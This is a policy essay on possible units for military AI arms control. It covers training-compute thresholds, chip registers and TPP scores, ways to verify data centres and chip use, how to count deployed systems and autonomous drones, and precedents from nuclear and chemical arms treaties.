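| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Developers must publish safety information and report incidents |
| MIRI draft, lower threshold | 10²² | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
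| MIRI draft, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | Nobody may carry out the run |

Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the example would take six times the compute allowed by MIRI's upper threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded that threshold by mid-2025. Nobody could recall the models whose weights were already public, so the draft would instead limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

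For runs between the two main thresholds, a developer would have to hand over its code and an estimate of the compute, and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

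Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use. One precedent they cite is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests. A limit on compute per run would likewise restrict the size of each training run but not the number of runs.

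MIRI's draft would keep track of chips but would set no national ceiling on them. Any group of chips with more processing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Each country would submit a register of these chips, with their locations, types and any serial numbers, within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, much as START I counted an empty silo until its owner destroyed it.

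The cut-off of 16 chips fits the limits on training. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to do 10²² operations and about two years to do 10²⁴.

### Adding up unlike chips

A ceiling on chips would require a way to add up different models. US export controls use a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits in each number).

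The formula multiplies by 2 because each step consists of two operations. An H100 does 494.5 trillion steps a second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many steps, so the score is the same. Nvidia's older A100 scores 4,992, so one H100 counts as slightly more than three A100s. Transformer reports You's similar judgement that the H100 is about three times as good in practice.

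TPP works less well for comparing chips that differ in their balance of processing power and memory. It ignores memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a large model. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay under the American limits. Its TPP is 2,368, or 15 per cent of an H100's, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. MIRI's draft applies its cut-off of 16 H100s to both processing power and memory. A group of H20s would exceed the cut-off at 107 chips by processing power, but at only 14 by memory. As with missiles, how many of one type should count as one of another depends on what the parties fear. A government worried about new training runs would look at processing power, while one worried about the use of existing models would care more about memory.

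The United States tried to ration chips with this score in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule let close allies buy chips with few restrictions and largely shut out countries such as China and Russia. Most other countries each received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so each quota equaled about 50,000 H100s.

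The quota had large exceptions. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's quota. Thirty such buyers in one country could have imported about 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the quota allowed in three years. Companies that met American security standards could apply for separate, much bigger allowances.

In May 2025, before importers had to comply with the quotas, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Gupta and Reddie point out that the Commerce Department justified the decision by citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations, without discussing the weapons that the rule was supposed to keep others from obtaining. That December the administration allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which is more capable than the H100, in return for a share of the revenue.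 Gupta and Reddie argue that a threshold is easy to bargain away when nobody has defined the harm it is meant to prevent.

A treaty would be harder for one government to rewrite, but its negotiators would still have to explain why 50,000 H100s were acceptable and 60,000 were not. Counting would also be more difficult, because the United States and China would each have to count chips that the other made at home, whereas the Commerce Department could count chips as companies applied to export them.

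### Checking where the chips are

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compares this task with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In both cases, inspectors must deal with private companies as well as governments, protect commercial secrets and account for something with both peaceful and military uses.

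Baker describes how inspectors could check a register of chips:

1. Every advanced chip has a unique identifier, and its owner reports where it is.
2. Inspectors choose identifiers at random, and the operator of the data centre has to produce those chips.
3. The inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and compare the building with its plans, in case it has a hidden room.
4. At chip factories, instruments record how much the machines produce, and monitors at the gates check what leaves.

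Sampling works well here because data centres hold so many chips. Suppose an operator has secretly removed 200 of its 10,000 chips. If inspectors ask to see 150 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent.

Checking the chips on a register does not reveal chips that were never on it. The IAEA learned this from Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the sites that inspectors visited. The agency discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the Gulf War of 1991. Many countries later accepted stronger rules that help the agency look for undeclared sites. Baker proposes searching for secret data centres with satellites, intelligence and records of equipment purchases, and inspecting suspicious buildings at short notice.

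Inspecting the world's large data centres seemed manageable in 2023. Baker cited estimates of between 100 and 1,000 of them, while the IAEA was making about 2,900 inspections a year. Companies have built many data centres since then, so the comparison is probably less favourable now.

### Checking what the chips do

Finding a chip does not reveal how its owner has used it. An inspector can measure uranium to tell reactor fuel from bomb material, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that computations leave no physical traces. The IAEA can estimate how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb and schedule its inspections accordingly. AI has no reliable equivalent, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly.

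The main alternatives to physical traces are records and sensors. A data centre could keep a usage log showing which programs its chips ran and when. The chips could support the log through hardware attestation, in which a secure part of each chip signs a statement about the work the chip has done, using a cryptographic key that the owner cannot copy. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose a secure processor that would also block forbidden runs, while keeping the details of permitted ones private. Rivals could rely on these methods only if each side believed that the other had not hidden a back door in the chips.

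In 2023 Baker relied mostly on mechanisms built into the chips and concluded, with reservations, that the foreseeable problems could be made no harder than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. Governments would first have to develop secure, private and affordable ways to check the hardware and set up a limited inspection system they could expand later.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) widens the approach to six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could fit some of the devices and sensors to chips already in use, which removes one obstacle to the earlier plan.

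A power meter could reveal a run missing from the log. Suppose it shows that 10,000 H100s worked for 90 days, but the logged runs account for only 60. At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in the other 30 days. Inspectors could then ask the operator what the chips did in that time, although they would not know from the meter whether the chips had trained a model or served customers.

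Baker and colleagues are also more explicit about how much work remains. They expect a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, consulted experts' estimates for checks built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

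### Small models on modest chips

This effort is worthwhile only if compute is related to military power. The clearest reason to doubt that link is Gupta and Reddie's evidence that Ukraine's armed forces run their small models on the Jetson Orin, an Nvidia computer small enough to fit on a drone.

If training such a model takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, one H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed could do it in about seven hours. The run would use a thousandth of the compute of the smallest run that MIRI's inspectors would monitor, and a ten-millionth of the threshold in California's law. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of university projects.

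Gupta and Reddie give a second example, Zhousidun, a Chinese-made set of images for training a model to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such a model is dangerous mainly because of the choice of images, which a count of operations does not measure.

The objection is weaker for large general-purpose models. The Claude model that hackers used in 2025 and the systems on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil site came from companies that train on large clusters, and a compute limit could have delayed models like them. Gupta and Reddie show that such a limit would miss many weapons, but not that it would miss every important one. Training compute would be of little use in a treaty on target recognition in drones, but it could be a rough guide in one on the most capable systems for cyberattacks, at least for a while.

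### The same ability for less compute

Training compute becomes a less accurate guide to capability each year because developers keep finding better methods and data. To measure this effect, Epoch AI calculates how much of the improvement in leading models is explained by extra compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold.

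The table shows how much training compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Years from now | If efficiency rises threefold a year | If it rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the sixfold rate, a model that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train would fit under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ within three years. Its training would also become much easier to hide, because it would need fewer chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed, but two years later about 800 could train the same model in the same time. MIRVs had similarly made the launcher a less useful unit, but they required new missiles that radar could track in flight. An engineer can take knowledge of a better training method to another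 company.

The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more civilian work under inspection. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. The draft also bans research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues accept that such a ban is normally a bad idea but argue that if only compute were limited, progress could continue through better algorithms. Enforcing the ban would require governments to monitor what researchers study, which is a much larger task than counting operations.

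Developers are already achieving more with less compute than outsiders expected. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, IT之家 reports. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves") adds that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said these included models that advanced the frontier and that people often overestimate the compute behind them.

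On those figures, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold in the California and New York laws, although one larger model would keep Anthropic within California's definition of a frontier developer. The disclosure also suggests that a limit would be hard to verify from outside, since analysts who have followed Anthropic closely for years still made estimates that were too high.

### Reasoning, and runs in many places

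Developers can also improve results without a new training run. Many models now reason at length before they answer, which takes compute at the time of use. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations, twice its number of parameters, to produce one token. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times higher, but none of it counts as training compute.

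A limit on chips would cover both training and running a model, since both require chips. It would also restrict how many copies could run at once, which a ceiling on models would not. Chips are the better unit in this respect, although small models on drones would need very few of them.

Splitting a training run across several sites is a problem for both units. Chips used to have to be close together because they exchanged data constantly during training. Newer methods let separate groups of chips exchange results only occasionally. Suppose a government hid 100 groups of 16 H100s in ordinary office buildings, at a cost of about $50 million. If splitting the work caused no loss of speed, the groups could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. MIRI's draft would count them as one cluster because they were working together, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.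 The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer could also rent capacity in a country outside the treaty.

### Compute as a warning

Daley accepts that training compute is a temporary substitute for capability and suggests using it to decide which training runs should be monitored, without limiting the size of models. In the agreement Daley imagines, the United States and China would each have to declare any run above a certain amount of compute in advance and allow monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that were difficult to falsify. A joint office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something did not match.

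The advantage of counting training compute is that a large run needs chips, electricity and coordination, which leave evidence before anyone can use the model. Each government would be less likely to face a sudden leap by the other. Daley emphasises that the warning has to come during the run, because a state that finds out after the model has been trained and copied has learned too late to prevent it. The time for warning can be short, since a run that takes 100 days on 29,000 H100s would take about ten days on 290,000.

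Such a bargain also depends on what the governments expect from the race. If both think a small lead will soon disappear, each gains from knowing what the other is doing, but a government that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to warn the other.

Daley argues that better monitoring could make the agreement harder to keep, even where both sides want it. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, an inspector might examine how a cluster's chips connect, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The same information could reveal how quickly the country can assemble computing power, which sites do secret work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. AI increases the danger because it can combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. The inspected country also has to consider what a future AI system might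 find in records it hands over today.

Daley describes the result as a loop. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis can reduce how much openness a state can safely allow, while its partner still needs the same minimum.

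Baker is more hopeful. In nuclear arms control, Moscow and Washington told each other where their missile bases were and let foreign inspectors stand beside covered warheads. Baker thinks similar precautions could make the risks of chip inspections acceptable. That seems plausible for a register of chips, which reveals little more than locations and quantities. It is less convincing for monitoring what the chips do. A cover over a warhead hides everything except the number of objects beneath it, but nobody has yet built an equally reliable way to check a training run without revealing its other details.

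Daley proposes designing such a cover, so that monitoring equipment would report only whether a run complied and the inspected country could verify what information had left the building. The two sides would test the equipment together before their negotiating positions hardened. Daley expects this to slow the loop but not stop it. No such agreement exists, so there is no record of how quickly the loop would run in practice.

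### Compute and chips against the six tests

| Test | Training compute | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is discrete | No, it is a continuous amount that developers estimate | Yes, and each can carry a serial number |
| The other side can see it | Partly. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot measure one run inside it | Partly. Large clusters are visible, but small groups are not |
| It keeps its identity over time | Partly, because later training can add to the total | Yes |
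| Adding one is slow and costly | Only for a country that does not yet have the chips | Yes, because few factories make the most advanced ones |
| It tracks military effect | Poorly for drones, better for large models, and less well each year | Loosely, because software changes what the same chips can do |
| One side's unit is comparable with the other's | Roughly, if both sides train equally efficiently | Roughly, through a score such as TPP |

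Training compute resembles throw-weight in that it indicates what a developer might achieve, but the other side has to estimate it. Chips are more like silos, but silos had no civilian use. A ceiling of one million H100s per country would apply to hospitals, banks and film studios as well as the armed forces, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that to limit weapons. A separate ceiling on military chips would avoid this problem, but an army could rent civilian chips by the hour. Two governments could therefore agree to register their chips and declare their largest training runs long before they agreed on a limit for either.

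## Deployed AI systems as the unit

A treaty could count only the AI that armed forces have put into service. Chips used by hospitals and film studios would not count, nor would a model that no army had adopted. The count would also be closer to what governments worry about. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on what any one model can do. An army gains little from a new tool until it builds it into its training and routines.

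The parties would first have to agree on what one deployed system is.

### One tool at twenty headquarters

Suppose an army has a targeting-support tool at 20 headquarters. The tool finds vehicles in drone video, ranks them as targets and suggests a weapon for each. An officer accepts or rejects every suggestion. "One deployed system" could mean at least four things here.

| What the treaty counts | How it applies to this tool | Count |
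|---|---|---|
| Approved programmes | The army approved and bought the tool once | 1 |
| Fielded installations | Each headquarters has the tool on its own servers | 20 |
| Running copies of a model | Each headquarters runs one copy for each video feed, up to 150 at busy times | Up to 3,000 |
| Functions handed to a machine | Finding targets, ranking them and choosing weapons | 3, or 0 if only functions without human approval count |

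The army could change some of these numbers without changing what its officers can do. If all 20 headquarters connected to one central server, the number of installations would fall from 20 to one. On a quiet night with ten video feeds at each headquarters, the number of running copies would fall from 3,000 to 200.

Even programmes can be hard to count. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme with its own place in the budget. But the Marine Corps has its own licence for Maven and the Army has its own contract, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Maven could therefore count as one programme or as several.

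Lists of military AI often mix these meanings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 systems, 14 of them deployed. Project Maven has one row, and so does the Lancet, a Russian munition that destroys itself on impact and has been used widely by Russia in Ukraine. This is harmless in a survey, but a treaty that used the same rule would count all of Russia's Lancets as one system.

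### What "deployed" meant for a missile

New START could define a deployed missile as one in or on its launcher because a missile can be in only one place at a time. Loading a missile into a silo also takes a crew with heavy vehicles several hours in the open, where a satellite may photograph them.

A program can be in thousands of places at once, and its location reveals little about its use. It may sit unopened on a headquarters server for months, or run every day but only in exercises. Officials could count a program as deployed when it is authorised or when it is used, but outsiders can see neither.

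The White House budget office (OMB) surveys AI use in federal agencies every year. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use of AI as operational if an agency is actively authorising it or using it. The definition therefore covers tools that an agency has approved but nobody uses, as well as tools that staff use without approval. That is sensible for a government trying to find all its own AI, but under a treaty ceiling each government would have a reason to leave out both kinds.

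Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. A commander could change the category of such a weapon by giving an order, without changing its software.

### Five thousand drones overnight

Suppose a treaty allows each side 500 deployed drones that can select and attack targets without a person's approval. One government has 5,000 armed drones, all remotely piloted, and truthfully declares that none are autonomous. Its engineers have finished an autonomy program and stored it on a server. The program does not count toward the limit because it is not deployed.

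One evening the government orders its military units to install the program. If a technician needs two minutes for each drone, 20 technicians can update all 5,000 in a little over eight hours. By morning the government has ten times its allowance. Satellite photographs would not reveal the change, because the same drones would be in the same sheds.

Inspectors would have little trouble detecting the change if they arrived the next day and could read the software, since any drone they chose would contain the program. But a government that planned to break the limit would probably install the program just before using it. Until then, inspectors could correctly report a count of zero for years, and the methods that Mittelsteadt describes for finding AI inside a drone would not help, because the program would not be there yet.

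Just as New START's ceiling of 800 included empty launchers, a drone treaty could have a second ceiling for drones that could run an autonomy program. That ceiling would probably cover every armed drone with a camera and a reasonably modern onboard computer, so the parties would again be counting drones.

The example is invented and makes breakout look somewhat easier than it would be. Perry World House argues that armed forces take years rather than months to absorb AI. Units that had never practised with autonomous drones might use them badly or not trust them. However, a government could train a few units in simulators, and the other side would be no more likely to see that training than to see the update. Slow absorption might limit how much the government gained from the first night, but the other side would still have nothing to count.

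### Can governments count their own systems?

Each government in the strategic arms treaties knew how many launchers it had, but evidence from the United States, which publishes more than most countries, suggests that a defence ministry may not know the number of its AI systems.

Congress asked the Pentagon for a list of all its AI activities, and in April 2021 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center delivered one with 685 entries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The entries were project and budget accounts that included some AI work. An account might pay for several tools, or for research that never led to one. The list left out all classified work and everything funded from operations and maintenance budgets, and officials could not estimate how much AI work was missing.

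GAO also surveyed 39 organisations within the department and found no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it. Officials said AI is hard to track because it is usually a component of another system. In a companion GAO report, the official in charge of the list described it as "typically a piece of a program, rather than a program itself". The companion report also found that most of the department's AI for warfighting was still in research and development, so even a complete list of projects would have been a poor guide to what was in service.

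The Pentagon issued a common vocabulary for AI in September 2023 and later gave the budget office a high-level roadmap for recording its AI investments. GAO then closed its recommendation on the inventory. But the recommendation had asked for a plan, so closing it does not show that the Pentagon now has a complete inventory. More than three years after the list of 685, the Pentagon's chief AI office, CDAO (2024), said it was still "building an initial list of AI use cases" for internal use.

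Outsiders cannot check that list. Civilian agencies must publish their AI uses every year, but OMB's guidance exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and AI in any national security system. A separate 2024 framework required national security agencies to inventory their "high-impact" uses every year, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge of National Security?* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) reports that President Trump replaced the memorandum behind that framework with NSPM-11 in June 2026. The change leaves it uncertain whether the inventory is still required.

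The civilian inventory shows how much such a count depends on its rules. It lists 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports this as an increase of 105 per cent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the first starts from an early 2024 total of 1,757 and the second from a later one of 2,133, which includes agencies that reported late.

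NASA accounts for a large share of the growth. Its reported uses of AI rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to report research projects that it had previously left out. If a country's declarations under a treaty rose this much, the other side would reasonably suspect either a breakout or years of cheating.

The inventory also counts very different things equally. OMB considers it "impracticable" to list every instance of AI in commercial software, so agencies can report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and sorting email, collectively. An agency that gives a chatbot to 10,000 employees can report all the drafting they do with it once. Most of the 3,611 uses are not in regular operation, because the total includes projects in development, pilots and retired uses.

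OMB and the Pentagon did not design these lists for arms control. A government under a treaty would have stronger reasons to keep good records, but also stronger reasons to keep its total low. OMB tells agencies to include a use when in doubt, while a defence ministry near its ceiling would leave it out.

### Reviews of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, might be a better starting point because it concerns particular weapons instead of budgets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on armed vehicles that people operate remotely. Breaking Defense reports that officials make a series of go/no-go decisions set out in a one-page flowchart, and that a working group oversees the process.

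These reviews determine whether a weapon may go ahead. They could supply a list of approved designs, which is close to the first meaning of a deployed system, but they would not show how many of each design were in service or which mode a unit was using.

The list would also depend on a disputed definition. The United States defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2021 that the American inventory contained none. Critics cited by Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the same definition could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which would put the American total in the thousands. No definition is generally accepted in international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

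The American definition may soon change. Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. CSIS wants the update to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons. Just Security argues for tighter definitions without an overhaul. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law.

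Annual review is good policy for a technology that changes this quickly. But a treaty that used the American definition would let the United States change its own total every year by revising that definition, and other governments would insist on one that no single party could rewrite.

### Running copies and inference capacity

Counting running copies would fix a flaw in the ceiling on models, which does not limit how many copies of each model can run. A copy starts running when a computer loads the model's weights into memory, and stops when the computer clears them. Cloud software starts and stops copies automatically as demand rises and falls, so a declaration of running copies would be out of date within minutes.

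The parties could instead limit inference capacity, the computing available to run models. This would cap the total work of all the copies without counting them, much as a ceiling on throw-weight capped total payload without fixing the number of warheads. The number of copies would still vary widely. Not counting the extra memory a model needs while it works, 1,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold the following numbers of copies at one byte per weight.

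| Size of model | Memory for one copy | Copies on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 7 GB | 11,000 |
| 70 billion weights | 70 GB | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion weights | 1,000 GB | 76 |

The number of copies does not reliably measure work either, because one copy of a large model can answer many people's requests at once. So capacity is the better unit, provided that inspectors can tell which chips are military.

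For chips in a sealed military data centre, they probably can. But armed forces also use cloud computing, which GAO's companion report defines as "on-demand access to shared pools of configurable computing resources". Suppose a commercial data centre has 100,000 chips and a defence ministry normally rents 1,000 of them. Counting the whole building would overstate military capacity a hundredfold and put every other customer's computing under an arms limit. If the treaty counts only the rented chips, the ministry can rent 20,000 more on the first day of a war.

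Outsiders would have trouble seeing that increase, because the chips were already busy with other customers' work and the building would use about as much electricity as before. The company's billing records would show the increase, unless the ministry had rented through a contractor. A treaty could require all military AI to run in declared buildings, but inspectors would have to examine the computing work of banks and hospitals to confirm that none ran elsewhere.

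Inference capacity is an even worse measure for drones, because each carries its own small computer, which has the same capacity whether it is stabilising the camera or choosing a target.

### Functions, and a count of zero

The remaining option is to count the tasks that armed forces have handed to machines. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recommends that anyone who calls a system autonomous should specify which of its functions are autonomous and within what limits. For example, a drone might navigate by itself while a pilot chooses the target. Describing systems by function is more precise than using a label like "autonomous drone", and it would work equally well for software at a headquarters.

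Functions are hard to add up, though, because ranking targets and firing at them are not equal units. It is also unclear when a person has handed a function over to the system. If an officer at one of the 20 headquarters approves 300 suggested targets in an hour, each gets an average of 12 seconds. Under the American definition, the tool is not an autonomous weapon because the officer makes the final decision. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would still put it under closer oversight, because their criteria include AI that only advises on the use of lethal force.

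American doctrine is moving toward this boundary. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In them, the Pentagon anticipates a change from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. An outside observer could not easily tell when that stopped being true, because the same staff would be looking at the same screens.

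A ban avoids some of these problems. If the permitted number is zero, nobody has to decide whether 20 installations are one system or 20, and a single confirmed case is a violation. SALT II, for example, banned the SS-16.

AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons is the most promising candidate for a limit of zero. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none appears to want such a system. *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world* (Rodgers and Horschig, 2026) proposes an international ban. It notes that Britain and France have already said that people will keep control of the decision, as did the United States and China in their 2024 statement. Russia has not made this commitment, arguing that nobody could verify such a rule.

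The Russian objection is largely right. To confirm that no AI could order a launch, inspectors would have to trace every route by which an order can reach the missiles, and no nuclear state will show a rival how to interrupt its launch orders. A government could show much less, by publishing its laws and procedures or letting visitors watch a drill at one launch site where two people must turn their keys. The visitors would learn that people perform the last step there, but not whether the order came from a president or a program. They would also learn nothing about AI that analyses warning data and reports to the president that an attack is under way, which a ban on AI launch decisions would not cover.

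Such a ban might still be worth having, because governments would be giving up something they do not want. But Perry World House notes that although governments have found AI launch easy to disavow, they have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

### Installations and running copies against the six tests

| Test | Installations | Running copies |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is discrete | Partly, because many users can share one server | Yes at any instant, but the number changes by the minute |
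| The other side can see it | Only if it has a building of its own | No |
| It keeps its identity over time | The hardware does, the software does not | No |
| Adding one is slow and costly | No, if the computers are already there | No, until the chips run out |
| It tracks military effect | Partly, since one headquarters may direct far more strikes than another | Poorly, because models differ in size and task |
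| One side's unit is comparable with the other's | Poorly | No |

Approved programmes are easier to count than either, since budgets and reviews already list them. But a ceiling on programmes would reward armies for merging them, which many want to do anyway. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, and CSIS describes a single battlefield program, Delta, that connects them. Delta would count as one programme under such a ceiling.

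## Does a limit on military AI need something to count?

A sceptic could draw a broad conclusion from the trouble with all these units:

1. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number.
2. Nobody can count anything in military AI that matters militarily.
3. So arms control cannot work for military AI.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first is a claim about the history of arms control, which includes many agreements without a ceiling.

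Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, come close to making this argument. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They accuse Washington and Beijing of making a "category error" in their July 2025 AI plans by treating AI as a class of weapons that suits the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control. The charge is odd in the American case, because they also describe the Trump administration as removing rules to win a race.

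Dodge and Hochberg see AI as a general-purpose capability that states compete for by building up computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model might help a lawyer, a fraudster and a biologist on the same day, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. They list hours of chip time, model weights, engineers and power stations, and write that none of these "are amenable to inspections or ceilings".

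According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these passages, the two authors edited it, and its ideas came from a conversation between one of them and Claude. Claude's role does not make the argument wrong, but the sentence about inspections and ceilings is sweeping and has no supporting evidence.

That claim is about right for model weights but too strong for chips, which inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg's policy depends on keeping track of chips. They want strict export controls against China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that cover even the chips already in circulation, and they complain that enforcement has gaps. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A register of chips would help enforce export controls as much as it would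 help a treaty.

Their stronger objections have little to do with counting. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while the rule of law would make the United States comply. They also think China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone slowed down. If they are right, a treaty with China would fail even with a perfect unit. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements as precedents. The Soviet record is more mixed than they suggest, since Moscow met START I's ceilings by the deadline in 2001.

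### Agreements that capped no numbers

Numerical ceilings are only one kind of arms control. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe three others. Some agreements keep the underlying technology from spreading, some prohibit a weapon but leave the technology alone, and some regulate how armed forces use a weapon in war. (The article grew out of a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

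The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling any biological weapons, so its negotiators never had to decide how many litres of anthrax should count as equal to a litre of plague.

Test bans prohibit an event. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Aircraft could detect an atmospheric test from outside the country by collecting radioactive dust. Underground tests are harder to tell from earthquakes, and Moscow and Washington could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The three governments left underground tests out of the treaty so that they could sign it without agreeing on a number. The two superpowers then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

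The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. They had to count the missiles to destroy them, but they didn't have to decide how many warheads each one counted as carrying, because the permitted number of missiles was zero. The ban also covered missiles with conventional warheads. Lamberth and Scharre point out that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile in this way because a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

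The first premise is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version is harder to dismiss. Even a ban needs a definition of what it bans, and the other side needs some way to notice a violation.

The INF Treaty shows how much can depend on the definition. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range above 500 kilometres, the threshold for the treaty's ban. Russia replied that its maximum range was 480 kilometres, which would have made it legal. If the American claim was right, every 9M729 was a violation. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

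An older ban failed because its definition was too narrow. Before the First World War, governments outlawed the use of projectiles to spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. Lamberth and Scharre note that the ban's wording technically allowed this.

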